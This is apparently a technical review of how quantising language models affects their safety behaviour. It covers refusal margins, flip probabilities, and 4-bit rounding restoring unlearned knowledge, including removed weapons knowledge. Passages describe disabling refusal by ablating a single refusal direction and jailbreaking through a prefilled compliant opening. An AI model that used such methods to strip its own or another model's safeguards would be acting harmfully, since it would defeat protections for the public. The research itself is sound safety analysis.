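Each prediction depends on all the tokens before it, as Budzinskiy and colleagues note, so one changed token can affect the rest of the answer. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.98, and rounding lowers the first by 0.03. A program that always picks the highest-scoring token will now pick the second. The full-precision and quantised models then predict every later token from different preceding text.

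No error bound on the weights limits the later differences between the models, which can no longer usefully be treated as rounding errors. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would be unchanged only 37% of the time. Most of these changes would be harmless, such as one synonym replacing another. But if the first words of a refusal change, the model may answer the request.

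Rounding errors in an attention cache also persist even when they don't change a token, because the model reuses the same rounded keys and values for every later token. The same errors therefore recur throughout a long answer, much as the same weight errors recur across prompts.

### Rotating vectors before rounding

Developers can make the noise model more accurate by changing the numbers before rounding them. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) explains the usual method, which multiplies a vector by a Hadamard matrix. For a vector of h entries, every entry of this matrix is 1/√h or −1/√h. The matrix rotates the vector and spreads each original value over all the new ones. Without rounding, rotating the weights to match leaves the layer's output unchanged.

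For example, the vector (8, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2) has one outlier. With 4-bit rounding, the step is 8/7, or 1.14, and the other three values become zero. Rotation turns the vector into (4.2, 3.6, 4.2, 4.0), so the step falls to 0.6 and rounding changes only the last value. Rotating the rounded vector back gives (8.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3). The small values stay nonzero, and the length of the error falls from 0.49 to 0.20.

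The benefit can be far greater for longer vectors. According to Jokar, random rotation lowers the ratio between the largest and the typical value from as much as √d to the order of √log d, where d is the number of entries. With 4,096 entries, the ratio drops from as much as 64 to about 4. QuaRot, a 2024 method, rotates the residual stream with Hadamard matrices and builds most of the rotation into the stored weights. Its successor, SpinQuant, learns the rotation from data.

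Rotation also makes the distribution fit the noise model better. Each new entry is a sum of many old ones, so it tends towards a normal distribution, and Federici and colleagues observed this in most layers. For a normal distribution, the noise model works with steps of up to one standard deviation. In a rotated vector of 4,096 normally distributed entries, the largest is typically 3.8 standard deviations from zero, which gives a 4-bit step of about 0.54 standard deviations. Treating the errors as evenly spread and equal in size is then a reasonable approximation, even at four bits. In one large layer of Qwen3 8B, rotation improved the concentration of the activations by more than 10 decibels, or a factor of 10.

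Rotation is a strong defence of the noise model against outliers, but it does much less about the other failures. The developer still rounds the rotated weights once, so the rounding errors are the same for every prompt. Many developers also apply GPTQ after rotating, which makes the errors depend on one another again. And if the quantised model generates one different token, every later input still changes.

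### Limits of rotation

Rotation works less well if one value is too dominant. If the outlier in the example is 80 instead of 8, the rotated vector is (40.2, 39.6, 40.2, 40.0) and the step is 5.7. All four entries round to 40.2, and rotating back gives (80.4, 0, 0, 0). The small values disappear, as they would without rotation, and the outlier is also wrong. The length of the error is 0.63 with rotation and 0.49 without it.

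*SignRot* (2026) reports this kind of failure in real models. When a massive outlier dominated a token, the rotated values formed separate clusters instead of a smooth distribution. Such tokens were rare, but they substantially increased the error in the layer where they first appeared. The paper proposes flipping the signs of selected entries before rotation, but this method does not yet handle tokens with several massive outliers.

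Several outliers can also combine so that rotation does not reduce the largest value. For example, rotating (8, 8, 0, 0) gives (8, 0, 8, 0). *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) shows that with a fixed Hadamard matrix, the worst case grows with the square of the number of outlier channels, divided by the length of the vector. By that measure, 64 equal outliers among 4,096 entries could cancel the whole benefit. Flipping signs at random before the rotation makes such a combination unlikely in a long vector, but still possible.

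Real activations also differ from the textbook distributions that researchers use to analyse rotation. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) measured the average magnitude in each token's vector relative to the largest and found that these distributions didn't reproduce the results. A bound calculated from the actual vector did much better and closely tracked the 4-bit error for each token. Lowering that bound cut the average error by 37.5% to 40.5% in four models. The bound is a useful precedent for prediction because it needs no assumption about how the values are distributed.

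With 4-bit floating-point formats, the benefit of rotation depends on how many values share a scale and how many are rotated together. Whalen and colleagues tested a random rotation of the whole vector on four models, each in MXFP4 and NVFP4, and it didn't improve average accuracy in any of the eight combinations. Floating-point error grows with the size of each value, so lowering the largest value doesn't automatically help. The important factor is how far the products in each sum reinforce one another, which a random rotation reduced by 3% to 15% in the typical matrix multiplication.

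*FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit attention, compared MXFP4 and NVFP4 on data with outlier channels in the keys, measuring the cosine similarity between the 4-bit and exact outputs (1 means that they point in the same direction). Rotation raised the similarity for MXFP4, which uses one scale for every 32 values, but lowered it for NVFP4, which uses one for every 16. NVFP4's smaller groups already limit how many values an outlier affects, and rotation spreads the outlier to other groups. In actual training, the effect was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

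| Format | Rotation | Measure | Without rotation | With rotation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | whole vector, random | average accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 37.2% | Whalen and colleagues |
| NVFP4 | whole vector, random | average accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B | 44.6% | 42.1% | Whalen and colleagues |
| MXFP4 | queries and keys, Hadamard | cosine similarity | 0.749 | 0.816 | *FLAMIA* |
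| NVFP4 | queries and keys, Hadamard | cosine similarity | 0.937 | 0.857 | *FLAMIA* |

Rotating only within each MXFP4 block is more reliable. *DuQuant++* found that this method notably reduced the error in Llama-3-8B. Jokar also reports that rotation within blocks helps MXFP4, while a fixed rotation of the whole vector badly damages it, but does not explain the difference.

Even without outliers, rotation cannot improve the alignment between activations and weights. Federici and colleagues found that many layers could gain more than 10 decibels from better alignment, but only through transformations that also stretch the vectors.

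Whalen and colleagues also tested a transformation that is optimal under the noise model, varying how much of it they applied. With Qwen3-4B in NVFP4, average accuracy was 64.5% when they applied it fully and 66.4% at three-quarters strength, compared with 70.7% at full precision. Full strength would have been best if the noise model's assumptions had held exactly. Real quantisers depart from the theory by rounding deterministically, sharing scales within blocks and using statistics from a limited sample.

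### Bounded error and harmless error

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 5.0 and 4.9. If rounding raises both scores by 0.1, the choice stays the same. If it lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the choice changes. Both errors have the same length and the same largest entry, so a bound on either measure does not distinguish them. The linearity theorem also ignores the direction of the error, which works for perplexity because perplexity averages over many tokens.

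A bound limits the size of an error but not its direction, so someone could deliberately choose a model's weights to make rounding harmful. The noise model doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that nobody has arranged the errors.

A developer doesn't need the noise model for weights. Subtracting the original weights from the rounded ones gives ΔW exactly, and running harmful prompts through the full-precision model gives the vectors h. Multiplying ΔW by h shows how much each layer's rounding changes its output on those prompts, and in which direction. This calculation leaves out how later layers respond and how errors from different layers combine, but it captures errors that the noise model misses. For the two compensated weights and the input (1, −1), the noise formula predicts a typical error of 0.04, while the direct calculation gives the actual error of −0.11.

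## Refusal as a yes-or-no result with a margin

A model either refuses a harmful request or answers it, but the choice depends on scores that vary continuously. Rounding shifts these scores, and the decision flips only if the shift is larger than the margin, which is the scores' distance from the point where the decision changes. Similarly, compressing simulation data moves a point to the other side of an isosurface only if the error is larger than the difference between the point's value and the value that defines the isosurface.

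### Measuring the margin

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "Sure". If "I" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 8, the margin is 4. With only these two options, softmax gives refusal a probability of 98%. With a margin of 1, the probability is 73%. A program that always picks the highest-scoring option refuses in both cases, so its output doesn't show how close the decision was.

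*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares whole replies, defining the margin as

m = ln p(refusal) − ln p(helpful reply).

If the refusal is 20 times as likely as the helpful reply, the margin is about 3. The paper applies this definition to harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, but it also works for harmful requests. Its weakness is that the margin depends on which two replies the tester compares, and a model can word a refusal or a helpful reply in many ways.

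Researchers at NC State similarly treat safety training as teaching an implicit two-way choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it.

If no score is off by more than η, the difference between two scores can change by at most 2η. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses this to guarantee a classifier's decision whenever its margin exceeds 2η. For example, a decision with a margin of 4 cannot change if every score error is below 2. Worst-case bounds for deep language models are usually far too loose to establish such a small η, so it is more practical to estimate the probability that the decision will flip.

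### The chance of a flip

Suppose rounding adds an error to the margin m, and that this error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The decision flips when the error is below −m, so

P(flip) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Only the ratio of margin to error matters.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies the same model to a vector h inside the network. It treats refusal as a linear threshold with margin w · h − θ. If each entry of h has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, then s is σ times the length of w.

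In the example below, s is 1.6 at 4 bits and doubles with each bit removed.

| Bits | s | Chance of a flip, margin 4 | Chance of a flip, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | below 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.8 | below 0.1% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6% | 27% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 11% | 38% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 27% | 44% |

A refusal with a quarter of the margin reaches the same risk at a precision two bits higher, because removing each bit roughly doubles the quantisation step. With symmetric integer codes, going from 4 to 3 bits makes the step 7/3 times as large. At 2 bits, the assumption of normal noise is also doubtful.

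Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful prompts, 80 with a margin of 4 and 20 with a margin of 1. The formula predicts about 6 flips at 4 bits and 16 at 3 bits. By the ten-point threshold for failure, refusal would hold at 4 bits and fail at 3. More than 90% of the expected flips at 4 bits come from the 20 prompts with a margin of 1. Using the average margin of 3.4 for every prompt would predict fewer than 2 flips at 4 bits, so a developer needs the whole distribution of margins.

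### Tests of the margin formula

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score answers so that a program can choose between them. They quantised eight models to 4 bits, using up to four methods on each. They measured s on half of the 2,985 answer pairs in a benchmark and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half.

The formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations of model and method. For one model with about a billion parameters, it predicted 7.3% and the actual rate was 3.8%. But the flips occurred where the formula predicted, with 89–100% of them at margins below 2s. Smaller models had a larger share of their decisions in this range, 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters compared with 7.0% at 8 billion.

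The formula did worse on language models that judge answers by choosing "A" or "B". For one 4-bit judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Decisions sometimes flipped at margins of 3s to 5s, where a normal distribution predicts almost no flips.

The margin therefore predicts which decisions will flip better than the normal curve predicts how many will. When one reward-model decision flipped and another did not, the one that flipped had the smaller margin about 93% of the time. When the test data resembled the data used to measure s, counting flips in a sample estimated the flip rate better than the formula did. On different data, the formula's average error was 0.59 points in one direction of transfer and 1.10 in the other, compared with 3.40 for the count. A developer might similarly measure s on harmless prompts and combine it with full-precision margins on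 harmful ones, although these tests did not involve refusals.

The margin also helps predict which failures quantisation causes. In a study of quantised agents, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), only 0.18% of failures were new, because rounding usually promoted an option that was already a close competitor. If refusals behave the same way, a prompt that the full-precision model occasionally answers is more likely to flip than one it always refuses.

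In image classifiers converted to 8 bits, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that thin margins identified the flipped predictions only when the models stayed accurate after conversion.

### The ceiling of one half

If an error is equally likely to raise or lower a margin, it flips a two-way choice at most half the time, however large it is, because only errors that lower the margin by enough cause a flip. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests would therefore still refuse at least 45% of them on average.

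A higher flip rate may mean that rounding shifts margins systematically. Suppose rounding lowers every margin by 3 and also adds noise with s = 1.6. A result with a margin of 1 then flips 89% of the time, and one with a margin of 4 flips 27%.

Fixed weight errors can cause such a shift even if the rounding method has no bias. The ceiling applies to an average over many possible sets of errors, but a published model has only one set, which may lower the margins of most harmful prompts together. In Kadadekar's study, refusals fell by 51 points with GPTQ, slightly more than the 50-point maximum that symmetric, independent errors allow on average.

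Another possibility is that the model is choosing between more than two options. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared the most likely next token in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. Where margins were thin, the errors lowered them in about 50.4% of cases, close to an even split. Yet with 2-bit weights, 94–100% of the top tokens changed. Any other token in the vocabulary can replace the top one, so if rounding put 100 tokens in random order, the original top token would stay first only 1% of the time.

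When quantisation changes a token, the model may still refuse in different words, for example if "Sorry" overtakes "I" as the most likely token. A count of changed tokens can therefore overestimate the loss of refusals. The one-half ceiling applies only after the tester has sorted every reply into two groups.

### Why refusal margins may be thin

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal vectors separately over harmful and harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at several layers and token positions and kept the difference that best controlled refusal.

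Removing this direction's component from every internal vector largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B answered rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

This makes refusal easy to disable deliberately, but does not by itself make it fragile to random error. In a long vector, very little of a random error lies along any one direction, so rounding is more dangerous if its error lines up with the refusal direction.

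Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, describe later studies that found several independent refusal directions, and one that found models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, about 75° apart. When they suppressed features related to the first direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about itself. The tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, but the results suggest that one margin may not describe every kind of refusal.

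Refusal also depends heavily on how a reply begins. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues that found refusal concentrated in the first few tokens. If someone writes the start of a compliant reply, the model often continues it. A few early comparisons can therefore decide the whole answer, and later tokens may not correct a mistake.

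Kaya's own experiments support this for one quantised model. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B answered fewer jailbreak prompts than the original when no opening was prescribed. The difference disappeared when Kaya made both versions begin their responses with "Sure, here is".

The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, produced harmful content more often only after Kaya supplied a strongly compliant opening. Many of its replies then sounded like refusals before complying. The margin at the first token would therefore reflect only part of what determines the outcome.

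Kaya also measured how far rounding moved the models along their refusal directions. Several altered versions of Qwen moved nearly as far towards compliance as the 4-bit version but did not become more compliant, so movement along this direction was not enough to predict a loss of refusals.

### Flips that average accuracy hides

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared individual answers before and after compression. Accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the original model's, but nearly all the quantisation methods tested changed a significant share of answers. Fewer answers generally changed on easier tasks, as the margin account predicts if models answer easy questions with wider margins.

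Accuracy can stay flat because new mistakes cancel out corrected ones. In one of Shewale and colleagues' reward models, quantisation made 60 correct decisions wrong and 59 wrong decisions correct. This changed 4% of the decisions but shifted accuracy by only 0.03 points.

Changes in individual decisions cancel out less on safety tests because a well-trained model refuses most harmful prompts. Suppose a model refuses 950 out of 1,000 prompts, and quantisation turns 10% of refusals into answers and 10% of answers into refusals. The model loses 95 refusals and gains 5, so its refusal rate falls from 95% to 86%. On a test where it refuses 500 prompts and answers 500, the same flip rate leaves the total unchanged. Symmetric noise can therefore lower a high refusal rate while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

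### Tiny rounding differences and whole answers

Even full-precision models can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers may change the order when they process different numbers of conversations together or use different software.

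These differences matter most when scores are nearly tied. In Almeida Felicio's tests with 16-bit scores, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps, so a long answer is likely to contain at least one tie. A tiny change can then lead the model to choose the other token, which can alter the rest of the answer.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured changes in the decisions of two models that decide without writing a long answer. Restarting the same software changed up to 20 decisions in one model and 22 in the other, less than 1% of the total. The share of decisions that four-bit quantisation changed was at least 5 percentage points higher than the share changed by any source unrelated to quantisation.

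Long answers are less stable. Kaya tested three small chat models at 8 bits. The rounding barely changed how well they predicted reference text, but only 7–35% of their replies to harmful requests with a supplied opening matched the full-precision replies word for word. The safety label changed on 3–10% of prompts, but the overall rate did not change significantly. Repeating the test with the original weights gave identical text every time, so the rounded weights caused these differences.

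A few changed labels at 4 bits are therefore weak evidence of a safety loss. Kaya compares the change in the overall rate at 4 bits with the change at 8 bits, which shows whether more labels flip in one direction than the other.

### Random noise compared with real rounding

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz added random noise to models' activations. The noise was independent of the input, as in the simplest error model. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while reasoning stayed largely intact.

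This supports the idea that refusals can fail without any special pattern in the error, and it is what one would expect if refusal had thinner margins than reasoning. However, the increase alone doesn't show that the prompts with the thinnest margins were the ones that flipped, or that rounding does the same damage as noise of the same size.

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested noise and quantisation on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table includes the weakest setting for each type of noise.

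| Change to the model | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise | 9.58 | 65.0% | 14.2% |
| Weight noise | 10.43 | 64.9% | 14.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 65.3% | 21.0% |

All three changes lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but 4-bit rounding increased harmful answers by more than twice as much as either type of noise. The gap was similar under two other ways of labelling the answers. For this model, choosing a noise level by its effect on accuracy would have underestimated the safety loss from rounding.

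Very strong noise can remove refusals without making the model more helpful to someone with a harmful request, and a margin between refusing and complying doesn't describe this failure. At the strongest activation noise, the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase rose from 31.5% to 56.0%, but the share that HarmBench's classifier labelled harmful fell from 25.7% to 23.3%. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that some models that reuse their layers stopped refusing under strong noise, but produced broken or off-topic text instead of harmful answers.

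Razan and Shivam (2026), whose results Kaya summarises, ran a more direct test. They compared random weight noise with 4-bit rounding, using the margin between refusing and complying at the first token. The refusals with the smallest margins broke, as the margin account predicts, but the noise model predicted too few flips.

Rounding might also shrink the margins. Kaya cites a study of sixteen models by Wu and colleagues that found shrinkage rather than random noise. Shrinking a margin cannot flip a decision on its own, but it leaves less protection from remaining noise. When s is 1.6, halving a margin of 4 raises the chance of a flip from 0.6% to 11%, the same effect as removing one bit. But when Shewale and colleagues added shrinkage and a constant shift to their formula, its predictions improved in only 17 of 30 cases.

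Kaya tested whether the pattern of the rounding error matters by making altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Some had the actual rounding errors shuffled within each group of weights, and others had normally distributed errors of the same size. Across six copies of each model, the average change in compliance was close to zero. But individual Llama copies ranged from 7.3 points less to 6.5 points more compliant, so even random weight errors can shift many answers in the same direction.

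The real errors moved Qwen towards harmful answers by 6.2 points and Llama away from them by 10.3. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of both estimates, although neither reversed effect was significant on its own. Symmetric noise cannot explain this, because reversing its sign should make no difference on average.

Scaling the real errors up or down changed compliance roughly in proportion. At half their normal size, the errors barely affected Llama's ability to predict text, but the share of jailbreak prompts it answered still fell by 5.8 points. This fits the earlier argument that small errors can affect refusals more than perplexity.

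To predict such a shift, a developer needs to know which way rounding moves the margins, as well as how far it typically moves them. If the shift lowers every margin by b, the formula becomes P(flip) = Φ((b − m)/s). The layer-by-layer calculation described earlier is a starting point for estimating b, but it doesn't give the change in the final margin.

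## Small training changes that rounding can remove

Safety training often changes each weight of an already trained model only slightly. If that change is much smaller than the quantisation step, the old and new weights usually round to the same value. The quantised model might then behave as if the training had never happened. A developer could predict this by comparing the weights before and after training, without running harmful prompts.

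### The step-size argument

Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the 4-bit step is 0.1/7, or 0.0143. Training raises one weight from 0.0200 to 0.0210. Both values round to 0.0143, so rounding removes the change. Another weight rises from 0.0210 to 0.0220, crossing 0.0214, the midpoint between two allowed values. Its rounded value therefore jumps from 0.0143 to 0.0286.

At 4 bits, the allowed values are 0.0143 apart. If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between two allowed values, a change of 0.001 has a 7% chance (0.001/0.0143) of moving a weight past a midpoint, so the other 93% of weights round to the same value as before. At 8 bits the step is only 0.00079, smaller than the change, so every weight rounds to a new value. On this argument, the effects of training should survive at 8 bits and mostly disappear at 4.

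### Unlearning at 8 and 4 bits

Unlearning is a natural test because developers keep the weight changes small to protect the model's other knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two models from the MUSE benchmark: a Llama-2-7B trained on BBC news articles and ICLM-7B trained on the Harry Potter books.

The study used two basic methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits how far the model moves from the original. The study tested each method alone and with each of two constraints that protect other knowledge, making six combinations. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was 10⁻⁵ throughout.

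The table shows one constrained version of gradient ascent on the news articles. Scores measure overlap with the correct text, out of 100.

| Model | Continuing removed articles | Questions about removed articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
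| Unlearned, 8-bit | 15.3 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits the unlearned model scored 50.9 on questions about the removed articles, almost the same as the 4-bit original. A model that had never seen the articles scored 33.1, so rounding to 4 bits did bring back knowledge of them. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

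Zhang and colleagues report that the constrained methods left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Averaging both memory scores over these methods and both datasets gives similar figures, 23% and 86%. The 86% figure depends on comparing the 4-bit models with the original model quantised to 4 bits, which has itself lost some knowledge. Compared with the full-precision original, the 4-bit models retain about 62%.

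They explain this using the step-size argument, in which the original and unlearned models have such similar weights that most round to the same values. They write that a change must exceed the step to make a difference, but a tiny increase is enough if the weight lies just below the midpoint between two rounded values. The contrast between 8 and 4 bits fits their explanation, but it would also fit one in which rounding noise disrupts the unlearning, because that noise is much smaller at 8 bits.

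One of their results is hard to reconcile with the argument. After unconstrained gradient ascent, the model scored zero even on retained articles, and it still scored zero at 4 bits. If rounding erased small changes, the model should have recovered, unless these changes were much larger than the others.

### Later tests

Later studies agree less than their summaries suggest. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that retained knowledge of the news articles rises from 13% to 54% at 4 bits. But its scores for the standard methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication.

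In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods for removing content from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that 4-bit rounding brought the content back, while 8-bit rounding did not. They rounded adapters, which are small matrices trained alongside frozen weights, so their result doesn't directly show that rounding removes small changes made to larger weights.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, repeated the six combinations on the same benchmark and accepted the step-size explanation, but their results show little or no recovery. With constrained gradient ascent, the score for continuing the Harry Potter books fell from 99.7 to zero and stayed at zero when the model was rounded to 4 bits. The original model still scored 94.8 at 4 bits, so rounding alone had not destroyed the memory.

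Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide the clearest evidence against the simple argument in *Forgetting That Sticks*. They removed knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons from two models with eight billion parameters each. By their figures, the narrowest gap between allowed 4-bit values was 0.00084, and the standard methods changed weights by 47 to 828 times less than that. If the weights were randomly positioned between allowed values, at most about 2% would round to a new value.

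Yet most of the forgetting survived. Gradient ascent cut Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give, and 4-bit rounding raised it only to 31.0%. That model had also lost most of its general knowledge, but the forgetting also survived in a model that had kept most of its own. NPO cut that model's accuracy in chemistry from 53.3% to 25.3% and in general knowledge only from 60.3% to 53.8%, and 4-bit rounding lowered its chemistry accuracy further, to 22.7%.

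The largest recovery in Sadhu and colleagues' main tests was 13.3 points of accuracy, about half of what one method had removed from Qwen-3-8B. They present such gains as evidence that rounding erases small updates, but complete erasure would have restored nearly all the lost accuracy in every test.

### Unlearning methods built to survive rounding

Larger changes should be more likely to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SURE, which raises the learning rate to between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ and updates only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. Combined with one unlearning method on the Harry Potter books, SURE cut the 4-bit model's score on questions about the removed text from 33.7 to 4.8. However, the model's score on a general trivia test fell to almost zero.

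Abitante and colleagues train adapters at a high learning rate and merge them into the weights before rounding. In their best case, both memory scores stayed at or near zero at 4 bits. Sadhu and colleagues select the layers most responsible for the unwanted knowledge and make the changes there at least as large as the gap between allowed values. With this enlargement, Llama's biology accuracy was 43.0% in full precision and 39.0% at 4 bits. Without it, accuracy was 51.3% in full precision and 0.8 points lower at 4 bits, so the smaller changes also survived rounding.

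Wang and colleagues instead simulate rounding during unlearning, in the rows of weights where forgetting is most sensitive. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a method called MASC. After unlearning with MASC, the 4-bit model scored 28.8 on questions about the removed news articles, 9.4 points more than the full-precision model but less than the 33.1 scored by the model that had never seen the articles.

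### Why many small changes can survive together

Rounding preserves the average change in the weights and adds noise around it. In the earlier example, 7% of weights move, but each moves by 0.0143 instead of 0.001, so the average change is still about 0.001 (0.07 × 0.0143). The step-size argument leaves out the size of these jumps.

The two rounded models are about 3.8 times as far apart as the originals, measured by the length of the difference between their weights. It is therefore misleading to judge their similarity by the 93% of weights that are identical.

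Whether the training still has an effect depends on how the changes combine. Suppose an output is the sum of 4,096 products of a weight and an input, each input is either 1 or −1, and training raises or lowers every weight by 0.001. The table shows how far training shifts the output.

| Changes that push the output in the intended direction | Shift before rounding | Average shift after rounding | Typical random variation |
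|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.23 |
| 55% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 51% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Rounding barely affects the result when all 4,096 changes push the output in the same direction. About 287 weights then jump, and the random variation is roughly the square root of the number of jumps, or about 6% of the total. For the smallest changes that Sadhu and colleagues measured, only about 5 of the 4,096 weights would jump, and the variation would be about 45%. Other outputs and layers can average out some of this noise.

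### What could still remove a change

**Incoherent changes.** Rounding noise can hide a training update that barely shifts any one output, as in the last row of the table. The size of the shift depends on whether the individual changes push the output in the same direction after they are multiplied by the inputs. An update that mixes positive and negative changes can still survive, because rounding preserves each change on average.

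**Nonlinear layers.** Suppose training lowers an entry from 0.05 to −0.05, so that ReLU sets it to zero. If rounding then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the entry is positive and passes through ReLU 60% of the time without the training and 40% with it. Training still lowers the entry by 0.1 on average before ReLU, but no longer reliably makes ReLU set it to zero.

In a related explanation, Wang and colleagues argue that removed knowledge returns because unlearning works only in a narrow region around the final weights, and rounding pushes the model out of it. In a plot for one unlearned model, moving the weights in random directions affected forgetting much more than it affected retained knowledge. If they are right, random noise of the same size as the rounding error should also bring knowledge back, even though it does not tend to restore the original weights.

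In another result from Zhang and colleagues, rounding seems more likely to have removed the update than to have broken it with noise. After unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal vectors, the Harry Potter model scored zero in full precision on questions about retained material. At 4 bits it scored 41.8, compared with 50.5 for the 4-bit original. Noise rarely repairs a model in this way, although it might break a fragile edit. Counting how many weights differ between the two rounded models would help to separate these explanations.

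The 7% figure assumes that weights start at random positions between allowed values. If a developer fine-tunes a model whose weights have already been rounded, each weight may start exactly on an allowed value. A change of 0.001 is then far smaller than the half-step of 0.0071, so rounding to the same values again removes it from every weight.

This may have happened when Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026, *DAQ*) trained DeepSeek-V3 to converse in a distinctive style. They started from weights that DeepSeek had released in the 8-bit format FP8, and rounded the trained weights back to FP8. The style score, measured from 0 to 2, fell from 1.709 to 1.081, while general ability held steady. Choosing the scaling factors to minimise rounding error cut the score to 0.260, close to the 0.215 of the model before training. This choice may have restored the original allowed values, though the paper doesn't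 test this. Choosing scaling factors that preserved the direction of each change restored the style.

The risk may grow as developers release more models with 4-bit weights, because rounding such a model again after further safety training could remove the changes that training made, even with a fairly small rounding step.

### How large safety-training changes are

Preference training teaches a model to favour some answers over others, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 10⁻⁵. In Tulu 3, the unchanged share was 81.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates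 example answers, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

The weights that did change were spread over nearly all the matrices. Each change had a minimum size because the models use the 16-bit format BF16, whose allowed values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight near 0.02 that changes at all moves by at least 0.9% of a 4-bit step of 0.0143. Such changes can survive 4-bit rounding on average, but few weights move to a different 4-bit value, so the result is noisy.

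Changes from a single training step can be even smaller. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes QuRL, a method that generates practice answers with an 8-bit copy of the model and rescales the weights so that rounding does not hide the latest changes.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show in *BitDelta* that the exact size of each weight's change during fine-tuning matters little. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and store only whether each weight rose or fell, plus one average size of change for each matrix, which takes about one bit per weight. They then adjust these averages using a small text sample and add the simplified changes back to the original model.

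For Llama 2-7B Chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the TruthfulQA score was 44.95, compared with 45.32 for the full fine-tuned model and 38.96 for the original. Results were similar for other models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) found that even slightly altering the average size of the changes could sharply reduce performance.

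BitDelta doesn't show that the same change would survive ordinary 4-bit rounding. BitDelta bases its scale on the change itself, whereas 4-bit rounding bases its scale on the much larger weights. If the changes follow a normal distribution, keeping only their signs and their average size gives an error about 60% as long as the change. In the earlier example, the rounding noise is more than three times as long as the change. BitDelta's main tests measured truthfulness, mathematics and conversation, not refusals.

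### Whether refusal training resembles unlearning

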